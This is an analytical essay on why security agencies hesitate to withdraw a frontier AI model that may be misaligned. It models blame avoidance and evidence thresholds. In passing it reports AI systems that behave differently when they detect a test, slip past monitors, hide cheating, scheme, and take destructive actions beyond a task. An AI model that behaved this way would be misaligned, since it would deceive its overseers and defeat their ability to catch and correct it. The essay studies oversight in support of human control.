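# Why security agencies find it hard to withdraw an AI model they rely on: mission need and unequal blame

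## The argument and the decision it is about

Security agencies (armed forces, intelligence services, the offices that defend government networks) now use frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, in their daily work. Some writers on AI safety expect organisations that depend on such a model to be slow to give it up, even with good reason to think it dangerous. One reason is that the organisation needs the model. The other is that the official who withdraws it can be blamed by name for the next operation that goes wrong without it, while the danger of keeping it is spread across many people and many years and may never be traced back to anyone.

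Suppose an agency's analysts use a model every day, and evidence appears that the model may be pursuing aims nobody gave it. The evidence might be a strange pattern in the model's logs or a laboratory's finding about another version of the same model. It is suggestive but far from proof. Someone must decide whether the analysts can still use the model the next day.

An agency that withdrew its AI model would lose help with intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning, which *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists as the main uses. The model sorts incoming reports, summarises the long ones, compares possible plans, and writes or inspects code. Adoption has been quick. Pistillo and Stix (2025) note in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that in summer 2025 the Pentagon contracted OpenAI,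 Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes, including for warfighting. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its three million personnel. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth spoke of "embedding generative AI into our daily battle rhythm" (GovCIO Media, *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

Several people have the formal power to order a withdrawal. A programme manager can take the model out of one system. A chief information officer can revoke the authorisation that lets software run on the agency's networks. The head of the agency can drop the model throughout the agency, and a minister or president can do so across a whole government. The 2026 order to remove Anthropic's Claude from US military systems came from that political level. Pistillo and Stix point out that one of the Pentagon's own principles is that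 AI systems be "governable", meaning that people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

Withdrawal here means taking a model out of operational use, for all tasks or only some, permanently or for a time. An agency might let a suspect model keep summarising newspapers but bar it from sensitive networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made a similar temporary halt when it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents under test had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) records that the institute could resume most evaluation activity that autumn, once it had tightened its controls. Pausing tests is easier than withdrawing a model that an agency relies on, because it delays research but leaves no operation without its tools.

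### Why nobody can verify a current model

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Some authors use the word more loosely. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* applies it to any behaviour that diverges from what people intended, including minor errors such as telling someone to walk to the car wash. A model is unverified if nobody has been able to show that it behaves as intended in the conditions where it is used. Every frontier model is unverified at present. Nobody knows how many are misaligned in a way that would matter to an agency, for the same reasons that nobody has been able to verify them.

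Engineers can read conventional software line by line and work out what it will do. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and that behaviour depends on up to trillions of numbers that no one can read in the same way. So testers have to watch what the model does, and they can miss faults that appear only in conditions they didn't test. CNAS retells an experiment with a simple game-playing agent. In training, the coin that the agent had to reach was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent reached it every time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end anyway. It had learned to go right, and no test with the coin in its usual place could have exposed the mistake. War, as CNAS observes, is full of friction, deception and rapid change, so a model used in war will often face conditions that differ from those in its training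 and tests.

Tests can therefore show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Pistillo and Stix, whose memorandum draws on the experience of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, know of no evaluation that can guarantee a model will behave as intended. They recommend something closer to a background check, which looks for evidence against the model. Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80 percent of the time on some misalignment tests, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. This matters because, in the stress tests behind Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real.

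An agency could instead monitor the model while it works. That helps, but monitoring is becoming harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), AISI's December technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that developers "cannot yet guarantee" intended behaviour, and that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning, and they more often get past a monitor that sees only their actions. Still, as recently as May 2026 AISI judged that existing techniques "largely work well" for the systems of the day. OpenAI treats monitoring as an extra layer. Its system card for the Astra model, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, names the model's underlying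 alignment as the main protection and adds, "There is no substitute for this."

The official therefore cannot withdraw a model just because it is unverified, or the agency would have no models at all. Waiting for verification would not help either, so the official has to act on the probability that something is wrong with the model. The evidence threshold is how high that probability must be before the official withdraws the model, and the argument is a claim about what raises that threshold.

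### The argument in steps

1. The agency relies on the model. For at least some operations the model is mission-critical: the agency expects that losing it would make the operation fail or seriously weaken it.
2. If an operation fails after a withdrawal, people can see the failure and can name the official who ordered the withdrawal.
3. If the agency keeps a dangerous model, the harm is uncertain, may come late, and is easy to mistake for ordinary error.
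4. Officials weigh the blame they expect to receive, alongside the public interest, when they decide.
5. Officials therefore demand stronger evidence of danger before withdrawing a model than the public interest requires.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims, and any of them could be true of one agency and false of another. Step 5, the conclusion, follows only if withdrawing the model brings more blame overall than keeping it.

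Three million people having access to a chatbot does not by itself make any use of it mission-critical, and they could go back to doing much of that work by hand. But reliance can grow without anyone choosing it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI, reports that as agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically and hand over authority they never meant to give. The Pentagon, however, wants its models to be easy to swap. Its January AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) asked for system designs that let it replace components at commercial speed, and for new models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release. An agency that changes models that often should find it easier to drop one. But a quick upgrade is not the same as a withdrawal, because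 a newer model from the same developer may share the old one's faults.

The claim about visible failure is open to doubt, because a failure can be hard to blame on a withdrawal even when the order has a date and a signature. Operations fail for many reasons, and somebody has to make the case that the withdrawn model would have saved this one. Because of secrecy, the public also never hears of many intelligence failures, so blame for those would have to come from superiors, colleagues or a legislature's oversight committee.

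Research on current models gives better support for hidden harm. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that models commonly cheat on very difficult tasks and do not make the cheating clear in their output. An analyst who received such work would see a plausible report. Even when the damage is obvious, its cause may be unclear. Bollinger and colleagues describe an AWS coding agent that, given a routine bug to fix in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the production environment and caused a 13-hour outage. Such a failure could be described as misalignment or as a software fault, and an agency would have good reason to call it a software fault.

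Written warnings complicate this premise, however. The decision begins when evidence appears, and evidence usually comes in writing. Once an official has received a warning, keeping the model is also a dated decision by a named person. Political scientists would say that the warning has raised the decision's traceability, the chance that people publicly connect a bad outcome to a particular official's choice. If the model later did serious harm, an inquiry would find the warning. So the imbalance of blame may be largest when the signs are vague and unrecorded, and may shrink or even reverse as written evidence accumulates.

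American leaders have told officials how their superiors will judge them. The Department of War memorandum requires Pentagon staff to report monthly on how fast they are deploying its flagship AI projects. Decisions to fund or retire AI capabilities are to rest mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. A misaligned model that users liked would score very well on these measures. The memorandum also ranks the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". In the Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink tells every leader to "dismantle barriers" and calls successful execution "not optional". An official who reads these documents can guess that moving too fast will be forgiven more readily than moving too slowly. However, the documents are instructions, and they don't show how officials will act when they receive a warning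 about a model.

### Mission need and unequal blame

Mission need and unequal blame are separate obstacles, though people often confuse them. Mission need reflects the real harm of losing the model. Even an official who cared only about the public and had no career to protect would weigh the warnings missed and the plans botched without it, and might be right to keep a suspect model running through a crisis. Unequal blame distorts this judgment by making the official also weigh a harm that only the official would suffer.

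One way to separate mission need from fear of blame is to imagine that nobody could ever find out who had made the decision. Any reluctance to withdraw the model that remained would come from mission need, and the rest would have been fear of blame. No agency will run this experiment, so an outsider who sees an agency keep a doubtful tool learns little about its motive, since the tool may have been worth the risk. Such a case supports the blame half of the argument only if the tool's usefulness cannot explain why the agency kept it.

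The obstacles also reinforce each other. The more operations depend on a model, the more failures can be blamed on its removal. A fallback, meaning a replacement tool or manual procedure that the agency has tested and that can take over, reduces both obstacles. CNAS advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers, chiefly so that one model can check another and no single misaligned model becomes a common point of failure. A second supplier could also provide a replacement when an agency has to drop the first. Even with a good fallback, an official may be blamed for the first failure after the switch, including one the old model would also have made. Agencies can't rely on protecting officials from blame instead, because analysts would still need a working tool.

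Blame can also push officials toward withdrawing a model. The blame asymmetry is the blame an official expects for a failure after withdrawal minus the blame they expect for a harm after keeping the model, so it can be negative. After a public scandal about a rogue model, the officials who had kept it would be the ones afraid of blame, and agencies might then drop useful models on weak evidence.

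### Who makes the argument

Writers on AI safety have mostly made the case about AI companies, and mostly the half about need. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls it the simplest and most obvious response to an escape attempt to stop using the model. Its authors, who work on keeping control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, thought it plausible that developers would adopt this policy, but they did not take it for granted. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, was gloomier in a 2024 post that asked whether catching an AI in the act would convince developers to slow down or stop deploying it. He imagined a company whose AIs do most of its research and whose rivals are a few months behind. Colleagues who did not already share the worry could put a single escape attempt down to a glitch, and stopping would cost the company its lead. A later post, Redwood Research's *Handling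 schemers if shutdown is not an option*, draws the practical lesson: "We must explicitly consider scenarios where developers knowingly deploy scheming models." (A scheming model hides its misaligned aims from the people overseeing it.)

In 2024 this was a thought experiment. By August 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported that OpenAI staff shut down a group of misbehaving models only after the models had hacked another AI firm. The delay is weak evidence that staff were reluctant to shut the models down, since it was partly a failure of detection. Staff had cleaned up after one breakout but missed the next.

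Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the most direct statement about dependence in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that when important functions rely on an AI system, the technical ability to stop it can coexist with "strong practical pressures to keep it running". An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, and name independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures as ways to make intervention easier. Their account covers only mission need, not blame.

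Some specialists in national security expect nearly the opposite. Pistillo and Stix predict that models which seem unreliable will stall because buyers won't want them, users won't trust them and Congress won't fund them. CNAS thinks a lack of trust will increasingly limit the use of AI in security work. Both may be right about adoption, but we can infer little about withdrawal from their predictions. An official who removes a working tool will have to answer for the change, while declining a new tool leaves things as they were.

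The half about blame comes from political science. R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters respond more strongly to losses than to gains. Blame avoidance means choosing or presenting decisions so as to reduce the blame one may receive, and later writers extended the idea to public officials in general. Applying it to AI in security agencies is a further step. Weaver's politicians answered to voters, who could feel a cut in their benefits. A programme manager in an intelligence service answers instead to a few people with clearances, who may have read the same warning as the manager.

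## How unequal blame raises the evidence needed

For forty years political scientists have studied how fear of blame affects officials' decisions, mostly in welfare cuts, scandals and the regulation of utilities. Their work gives reasons to expect officials to be slow to withdraw a suspect AI model, and some idea of when they would be slowest. We can also calculate how much extra evidence such an official would demand.

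### How officeholders avoid blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, listed strategies to expect from politicians who fear blame more than they want credit. They keep awkward questions off the agenda, leave difficult decisions to others, find scapegoats, or adopt a position once it has become popular. An official who suspects a problem with a model could similarly decline to order the test that might confirm it, forward the warning to another office, blame the developer, or wait to drop the model until other agencies have done so. Only the last choice leads to withdrawal, and it does so late. If many officials reason this way, agencies will keep a doubtful model for a long time and then drop it almost simultaneously.

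Weaver's argument rests on what psychologists call loss aversion, the tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013) adds that people pay more attention to negative information than to positive, and that the same policy can please or anger them depending on how it is described. Withdrawing a model that an agency already uses is a loss that its users notice at once. The harm avoided is a gain, but people usually don't notice it, because the disaster the model would have caused never happens.

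Voters have sometimes rewarded governments for expanding welfare programmes about as much as they punished them for cutbacks. But the people who judge public servants may be less even-handed. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports that elected officials became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible when performance data were poor, but not when they were good.

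Hood, in *The Blame Game*, extended the idea from elected politicians to public organisations at every level. He distinguishes three kinds of strategy for avoiding blame. Presentational strategies use argument and spin. For example, an agency might describe a misaligned action as a software fault. Agency strategies involve arranging who is formally responsible. The head of a programme might have the developer certify the model, or ask an outside laboratory to decide whether it is safe. (*Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (2021) notes that research has found governments have more ways to avoid blame when they delegate tasks to third parties.) Policy strategies involve choosing rules and routines that leave an individual little to answer for.

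Policy strategies could favour withdrawal. If a rule required an agency to suspend any model that failed a certain test, the official who suspended it would only be following the rule. Without such a rule, the safest routine is usually to keep using whatever the agency has already authorised. Hood also argues that blame can do some good by helping to establish who is responsible. A manager who has to sign for a model has a reason to read the test results first.

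Hood, Jennings and Copeland, in *Blame Avoidance in Comparative Perspective*, define blame as a combination of perceived avoidable harm and perceived responsibility. This definition helps to explain why withdrawing a model might attract more blame than keeping it. If the agency misses a threat after a withdrawal, the harm can easily seem avoidable, because the model might have caught the threat, and responsibility can easily fall on whoever signed the order to remove it. Harm from a model that stayed in use might look unavoidable, because no test could have ruled it out. Responsibility for that harm would also be spread among the developer, the testers, the manager who authorised the model and the analyst who trusted its output.

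The same authors studied 106 responses by four heads of government (Clinton, Blair, Ahern and Chrétien) to scandals that threatened their careers. To some extent the leaders retreated in stages. They tended to deny the problem, then admit it but deny responsibility, and accept responsibility only when they could no longer hold the earlier positions. An agency that behaved the same way after an incident would first dispute that its model was misaligned, then blame the developer, and might withdraw the model only after both defences had failed. However, the behaviour of four leaders defending their personal conduct is thin evidence for how a bureaucracy would handle a faulty tool. An agency can also suspend a tool without admitting fault.

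Political scientists also distinguish what officials do before a blameworthy event from what they do after it. Before the event, officials quietly try to keep the trouble from surfacing or arrange for someone else to share the decision, as when those who grant early parole to dangerous prisoners rely on a commission of experts. But an official who hides a decision or hands it to others can't claim credit if it turns out well. After the event, officials defend themselves in public by every means they have.

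Fear of blame can make officials reluctant to withdraw an AI model before a scandal but quick to withdraw it once one breaks. An official who has received only a private warning can avoid blame by leaving the model in place, whereas an agency in the middle of a scandal about its model may drop it at once to look decisive. The reluctance is much harder to study, because when officials avoid blame this way, there is no scandal to investigate.

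Blame also requires someone to make the accusation. Hinterleitner (2020), in *Blame Games in the Political Sphere*, describes contests in which opponents generate blame and incumbents try to manage it. After a withdrawal, the likely opponents are the units that lost their tool and the company that lost its contract. Both know what the model could do and have an interest in saying so. If an agency keeps a model too long, it is less clear who would complain, because the people who knew of the warning may be the ones who ignored it.

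### Leaver's model of silent regulators

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) presents an economic model of this situation, in which only one kind of mistake provokes a complaint. A regulator oversees an electricity company whose costs are either low or high, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. The regulator gets an imperfect signal of the costs and then makes a tough or generous decision. The tough decision is to open a review to cut what the company may charge, which is right if costs are low. The generous decision, which can mean doing nothing, is right if costs are high.

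Regulators in the model want to make good decisions, but they also want future employers and professional peers to think they are competent. More competent regulators receive more accurate signals. The company never prefers a tough decision to a generous one, so it announces that it will complain publicly if the regulator is tough by mistake and will otherwise stay silent. As a result, the only mistakes that become public are tough decisions.

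If regulators care little about reputation, they all follow their signals. Once reputation matters enough, able regulators still follow theirs, because they expect a public test of their judgment to go well, but less able ones sometimes do nothing even when their signal favours a review. If they always did nothing, only able regulators would ever choose a review, so choosing one would prove ability and the less able would want to do it too. Regulators are therefore lenient more often than is best for society, even though none of them in the model is corrupt.

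For an AI model, withdrawal is the tough decision and keeping the model is doing nothing. The model's users and its developer take the place of the electricity company. Leaver's result suggests that the bias would be strongest in officials who doubt their own judgment about AI, a large group in most agencies. The bias would also depend on who can reveal mistakes. In Leaver's model, the bias disappears if every mistake comes to light, and regulators become too tough if only generous mistakes do. An outside evaluator who published the warnings that agencies had ignored would therefore push officials towards withdrawal, perhaps too far.

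Leaver tested the theory on American state utility commissions, whose members serve terms of different lengths. A commissioner with a longer term has more years to benefit from a good decision and returns to the job market later, so reputation should count for less. In the model, the weight on reputation is 1/((1+i)^(T+1) − 1), where T is the length of the term and i is the discount rate. At a 5 percent discount rate, the weight is about 6.3 for a two-year term and 2.9 for a five-year one.

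The commissions behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Among companies with the lowest operating expenses, for which a review was most likely to be justified, a six-year term was associated with a chance of review in a given year about 12 percentage points higher than a five-year term. Term length made no difference for companies with the highest expenses. An extra year in the term was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for the average household. The data did not support the rival theory that companies capture regulators with rewards, which predicted fewer reviews under longer terms.

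This is better evidence than most of the literature on blame offers, because it measures decisions instead of explanations given afterwards. But states choose how long their regulators' terms are, and although Leaver corrected for this statistically, states with long terms may differ in other ways. The setting is also unusually clear, because a rate review brings a company's costs out in court and people learn whether a tough decision was right. There may never be a comparable hearing after an agency withdraws an AI model. Still, military officers often change posts every two or three years, and if Leaver is right, such short postings would make the problem worse.

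### Deriving the threshold

To see how much evidence a blame-averse official would want before withdrawing a model, suppose the official must either withdraw it now or keep it for the rest of their term. The values below are illustrative, not estimates for any agency.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the model is dangerously misaligned | varies |
| h | Chance that such a model does serious harm during the official's term | 0.2 |
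| L | Size of that harm | 10 |
| q | Chance that withdrawal causes a mission failure | 0.05 |
| C | Cost of that failure | 1 |
| t_w | Traceability of a failure after withdrawal | 0.8 |
| t_k | Traceability of a harm after keeping the model | 0.2 |
| B_w | Blame for the failure, if people trace it to the official | 1 |
| B_k | Blame for the harm, if people trace it to the official | 1 |

On average, withdrawing the model costs the public qC, the chance of a mission failure multiplied by its cost. Keeping the model costs phL, because harm occurs only if the model is dangerous and the danger also materialises. The public interest favours withdrawal when phL is greater than qC, which means when

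p > qC/(hL)

With the values in the table, this is 0.05/2, or 2.5 percent. The public would be better off without the model if the chance that it was dangerously misaligned were higher than that. The threshold is this low because a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as a mission failure.

Now take an official who cares only about blame. Withdrawing the model brings expected blame of q × t_w × B_w, since the failure has to happen and people then have to connect it to the official. Keeping it brings expected blame of p × h × t_k × B_k. This official withdraws the model when

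p > (q t_w B_w)/(h t_k B_k)

The top and bottom of this fraction both equal 0.04, so the threshold is 100 percent. A probability can't exceed 100 percent, so the official has no reason to withdraw even a model that everyone knows is misaligned.

The official's threshold is forty times the public's, and dividing one formula by the other shows where the forty comes from:

(t_w/t_k) × (B_w/B_k) × (L/C) = 4 × 1 × 10

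The chances of failure and harm, q and h, cancel out. Traceability accounts for a factor of four, because people are four times as likely to connect a failure with a withdrawal as a harm with the decision to keep the model. The remaining factor of ten arises because the harm is ten times as bad as the failure but brings the official no more blame. If people could trace both outcomes equally well, the blame asymmetry would be zero, but the official would still want a 25 percent probability of danger before withdrawing the model. For the official's interests to match the public's, blame has to grow in proportion to the harm.

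An official can lose a job or a reputation only once, so blame can grow only so much. But a disaster ten times as bad would probably bring at least some more blame. The table shows how much the official's threshold depends on the assumption about how blame grows with the size of the disaster, and on some other assumptions.

| Situation | Threshold in the public interest | Threshold of an official who minimises blame |
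|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.5% | 100% |
| Tested fallback (q = 0.01) | 0.5% | 20% |
| Written warning (t_k = 0.8) | 2.5% | 25% |
| Fallback and written warning | 0.5% | 5% |
| Blame in proportion to harm (B_k = 10) | 2.5% | 10% |

A tested fallback makes withdrawal a fifth as likely to cause a mission failure, so both thresholds fall to a fifth of what they were. An official who would never have withdrawn the model might now do so. The fortyfold gap remains, because a fallback makes withdrawal less risky but leaves the blame unequal.

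To lower the official's threshold, the fallback has to prevent failures that people would notice. If it made failures less harmful but no rarer, cutting C from 1 to 0.2, the public's threshold would still fall to 0.5 percent, but the official's would stay at 100 percent unless critics also judged the milder failures less harshly.

Critics may also blame a withdrawal for failures that it did not cause. If one operation in twenty fails whatever tool the analysts use, and people blame the withdrawal for these failures too, the chance of a failure that the official might be blamed for rises from 0.01 to 0.06, even with the fallback. The official's threshold then rises to 120 percent, so the official would again never withdraw the model. A fallback would therefore protect an official better if the agency had published how often operations failed with the old model.

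A written warning also lowers the official's threshold, by making the decision to keep the model easier to trace. If the warning raises t_k to 0.8, the threshold falls from 100 to 25 percent, or to 5 percent if there is also a fallback. A blame-averse official therefore has a motive to avoid commissioning tests, because a bad result would create such a warning, and in the numbers above the official is safest when nobody has examined the model.

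The formulas use the same period for both kinds of risk, so they probably understate the gap. An agency would most likely feel the loss of a model in the first months, while its staff adjusted. A misaligned model might do its damage years later. If the chance of harm over the model's whole life is 0.4, and only half of that chance falls within the official's term, the public's threshold drops to 1.25 percent while the official's stays the same, making the gap eightyfold.

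### From thresholds to evidence

The threshold is a probability that the model is dangerous, so officials need a way to update that probability when they receive evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is dangerous after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is not.

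Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 99. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 would raise that chance to 2.5 percent, the public's threshold. Raising it to 20 percent, the threshold of the blame-averse official who has a fallback, would take a ratio of about 25, and no finite ratio could raise it to 100 percent.

A likelihood ratio of 25 is high for current tests. A test that caught 60 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe ones would have a ratio of 60/10, or 6. If an agency ran this test on a thousand models, ten of them dangerous, it would flag six of the dangerous models and 99 of the safe ones. Only 6 of the 105 flagged models, or 5.7 percent, would be dangerous.

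Anyone who told the official that the alarm is probably false would therefore be right. On the starting values, the public interest still favours withdrawal, because the 5.7 percent chance that the alarm is true is more than twice the 2.5 percent threshold. But a blame-averse official with a fallback would keep the model, because that official's threshold is 20 percent. In a later inquiry, the official could defend the decision by saying that about nineteen in twenty such alarms are false. If the official also had the result in writing, with t_k at 0.8, the threshold would be 5 percent and the same test would be just enough to justify withdrawal.

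If the agency ran two independent tests of this quality and both were positive, the combined ratio would be 36 and the probability that the model is dangerous would be about 27 percent. But two tests of the same model are rarely independent, because a harmless quirk in its behaviour that sets off one test may well set off a similar one. Tests can also miss dangerous models that recognise they are being tested. If this halved the detection rate to 30 percent, while safe models still failed 10 percent of the time, the ratio would drop to 3 and a positive result would give a probability of only 2.9 percent.

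With a fallback, the public's threshold of 0.5 percent is below the official's starting estimate of 1 percent. The public interest would then favour withdrawal before anyone had seen a warning, which looks odd. One reason is that the formula counts only mission failures as harm from withdrawal and leaves out the everyday work that the model speeds up. If slower work added 0.03 to that harm, the threshold with a fallback would be 2 percent. A clean result on the test just described could also change the answer, because it would lower the probability of danger from 1 percent to about 0.45 percent, just under the original threshold.

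The decision also depends on how likely the official thought the danger was before the test. Someone who began at 10 percent would reach 40 percent after one positive test, well above the 20 percent threshold. So two officials with the same fear of blame could see the same result and decide differently. Security officials who have used a model for a year without trouble may honestly put the danger at one in a thousand. For them, a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 6 would be much too weak to justify withdrawal, even if they considered only the public interest. An outside observer would find it hard to tell such an official from one who is afraid of blame.

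### Objections to treating officials as minimisers of blame

The most serious objection to the calculation is that hardly anyone thinks only about blame. Leaver points out that public employees repeatedly name both doing a good job and being seen to do one as their main rewards. She quotes a manager in Britain's National Health Service, interviewed by another researcher, who had "no intentions of falling over and making a mistake that someone can criticize".

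To allow for both motives, let the official add up the public's expected loss and w times the expected blame, where w is the weight the official puts on blame. The official then withdraws the model when

p > q(C + w t_w B_w)/(h(L + w t_k B_k))

In the example, w = 1 means that the official minds being blamed for a mission failure as much as the failure itself. The threshold is then 4.4 percent, compared with 2.5 percent in the public interest, and a single positive test with a likelihood ratio of 6 would be enough for the official to act. The threshold rises to about 19 percent with w = 10 and about 68 percent with w = 100. The extreme result of 100 percent therefore requires an official who minds the blame vastly more than the failure. Even a large distortion requires officials who would accept several failed missions to escape the blame for one. Some might, if the failures were small and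 the blame would end their careers, but this is harder to believe of officials who expect people to die if a mission fails.

Nobody knows the value of w for security officials. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, argues that analysts often invoke blame and credit as motives without understanding them well. The theory risks becoming circular, because we can always say that w was high if an official keeps a doubtful model, and that w was low or that keeping the model would have drawn more blame if the official withdraws it. Testing the theory requires varying the blame while holding the tool's usefulness fixed, which is easier in an experiment than in an agency.

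The formula also leaves out credit. An official who withdrew a model would look wise if the same model later did serious harm at another agency. If there is a 20 percent chance that events will vindicate the withdrawal of a dangerous model, and the blame-averse official values this credit half as much as a unit of blame, the official's threshold falls from 100 to about 29 percent. Such credit is more likely for a commercial model that many organisations use than for one that a single agency has adapted in secret.

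Another simplification is that the official must keep or drop the whole model, when real officials can also restrict its use. Suppose that barring the model from sensitive networks removes four-fifths of the danger and carries only a 1 percent chance of causing a mission failure. The public interest would favour the restriction once the probability of danger passed about 0.6 percent. An official who cared only about blame would impose it at 25 percent, and would never withdraw the model completely. That threshold is still forty times as high, but evidence can reach it. Restricting the model also helps the official show afterwards that they took the warning seriously. I therefore expect blame-averse agencies to restrict models much more often than they withdraw them.

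Waiting can also be the right decision. If a better test will be ready in a month, an official who withdraws the model now may have to restore it soon after. Suppose the model has failed one test, has a 5.7 percent probability of being dangerous, and poses risks spread evenly over a two-year term. Keeping it for another month causes the public an average loss of about 0.005, while a month without it causes a loss of about 0.002. If removing and then restoring the model adds a loss of 0.01 through retraining and paperwork, the official does better to wait for the test. But next month there may be another test to wait for, and the same reasoning would apply. Over the full two years, keeping the model would cause a loss of about 0.11, more than twice the 0.05 from withdrawing it at the start. Postponement is also a familiar way to avoid blame, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish it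 from waiting for a good reason. A deadline for the official's decision would help to distinguish them.

The blame for a catastrophe could be enormous. In the example, if the blame for a traced harm were forty times the blame for a traced mission failure, the official's threshold would match the public's. If it were a hundred times, the threshold would be 1 percent, and the official would be too quick to withdraw. An official who imagined being remembered for a disaster might well weigh the blame this way.

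Some writers on AI safety worry about a harm so great that nobody would be left to assign blame. Fear of blame would then give the official no extra reason to act, but concern for the outcome would. If L were 1,000 instead of 10, the public's threshold would be 0.025 percent, and an official with w = 10, who cares a great deal about blame but also about the public, would have a threshold of about 0.2 percent. At a threshold that low, the official only has to believe that such a harm is possible. For the worst outcomes, disbelief may therefore be a bigger obstacle to withdrawal than fear of blame.

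Finally, a superior can take the blame. If a minister signs the order and says so publicly, people may be much less likely to trace a later failure to the programme manager. Cutting t_w from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the manager's threshold from 100 to 25 percent. But the minister also has a reputation to protect, and the staged retreat that Hood and colleagues found among heads of government suggests that leaders often accept responsibility late. A manager can still make the minister more likely to sign by asking in writing for the order. The request gives the minister a dated warning, so the minister has to answer for keeping the model as well as for withdrawing it.

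## Experiments on blame and on decisions under accountability

Psychologists can give two groups of people the same decision with the same consequences, change one detail, and compare how much blame each group assigns. No agency could run that comparison with a real model. The experiments most relevant to withdrawing a model involve terrorist attacks, medicines, soccer coaches and doctors. Each bears on part of the argument, and most need some adjustment before they apply to a security agency.

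### Blame for attacks that seemed unlikely

An official who withdraws a model has most to fear from an attack that the model might have caught. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, studied how people blame a government that fails to prevent an attack. They first asked 60 students how, in principle, the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Of these, 55 percent wanted it to balance how likely each attack was against how bad it would be, and almost none wanted it to concentrate on the attacks that would bring it the most blame.

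When people assigned blame, however, they paid little attention to how likely an attack was. In the first study, 111 Princeton students rated from 0 to 6 how much they would blame the government if terrorists struck landmarks such as the Brooklyn Bridge with a hijacked aircraft, a truck bomb or a rocket launcher. Later in the session, in what looked like a separate study, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely terrorists were to try each attack. They rated a truck bomb as more likely than a hijacked aircraft (4.7 against 3.7) but would blame the government more for the aircraft attack (3.5 against 2.9). The correlation between a student's blame and likelihood ratings was close to zero (between .06 and .09).

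Half the students read that the attacks would kill about 50 people, and the other half that they would kill about 300, but this made no difference to their ratings. The threshold calculation similarly assumed that a much greater harm might bring an official no more blame. But in a later study, 115 adults rated twelve attacks, ranging from an outbreak of cattle disease to a nuclear explosion, and average blame rose steeply with the number of casualties (a correlation of .80). These adults saw all twelve attacks together, whereas each student saw only one death toll. The public usually judges one disaster at a time, as the students did. Still, a botched operation and a catastrophe differ far more than 50 and 300 deaths do, so blame may well grow over the range that matters for AI.

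McGraw and colleagues then tried to make people take likelihood into account. They showed the twelve attacks to another 180 adults and gave some of them a ranking from most to least likely, supposedly by experts. People who set budget priorities used the ranking, but people who assigned blame ignored it. The correlation between an attack's budget priority and its rank was .03 without the ranking and −.67 with it (negative because rank 1 was the most likely attack), while the correlation for blame stayed at about zero. Each group had only about 18 people, and when the researchers analysed each person's answers separately, the difference between budgets and blame fell just short of statistical significance.

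Ignoring the odds in this way is an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Suppose an official withdraws a model after calculating a 5 percent chance that this will cause a mission failure, and the failure happens. The calculation might have persuaded people beforehand, but it may do little to protect the official from blame afterward. Outcome bias would hurt an official who kept a dangerous model in the same way, so it does not by itself make blame unequal. But it gives officials a reason to worry more about how much a failure would upset people than about how probable it is. A bombing that the agency failed to prevent upsets everyone at once, while the slow harm from a misaligned model may not.

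It is harder to tell from this work whether expected blame changes decisions. In another of the studies, 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society, who are trained to weigh probabilities, completed a survey about 14 possible attacks. Each member rated either how much they would blame the government for each attack or how likely each attack was, and then set budget priorities. On average, priorities correlated .63 with blame and .23 with likelihood. Among members with a doctorate and at least ten years of experience, the correlations were .73 and .20.

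This seems to support the premise that officials weigh blame, but the experts may have wanted to prevent the worst attacks, which also attract the most blame. In the study with cattle disease and the nuclear explosion, the link between blame and budgets largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the severity of the attacks. None of the studies surveyed policy makers, who could lose their jobs if blamed. McGraw and colleagues nevertheless suggest giving some security officials fixed or lifelong appointments, as judges have. This suggestion fits Leaver's finding that utility regulators with longer terms were more willing to open a review.

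### Risky drugs and the status quo

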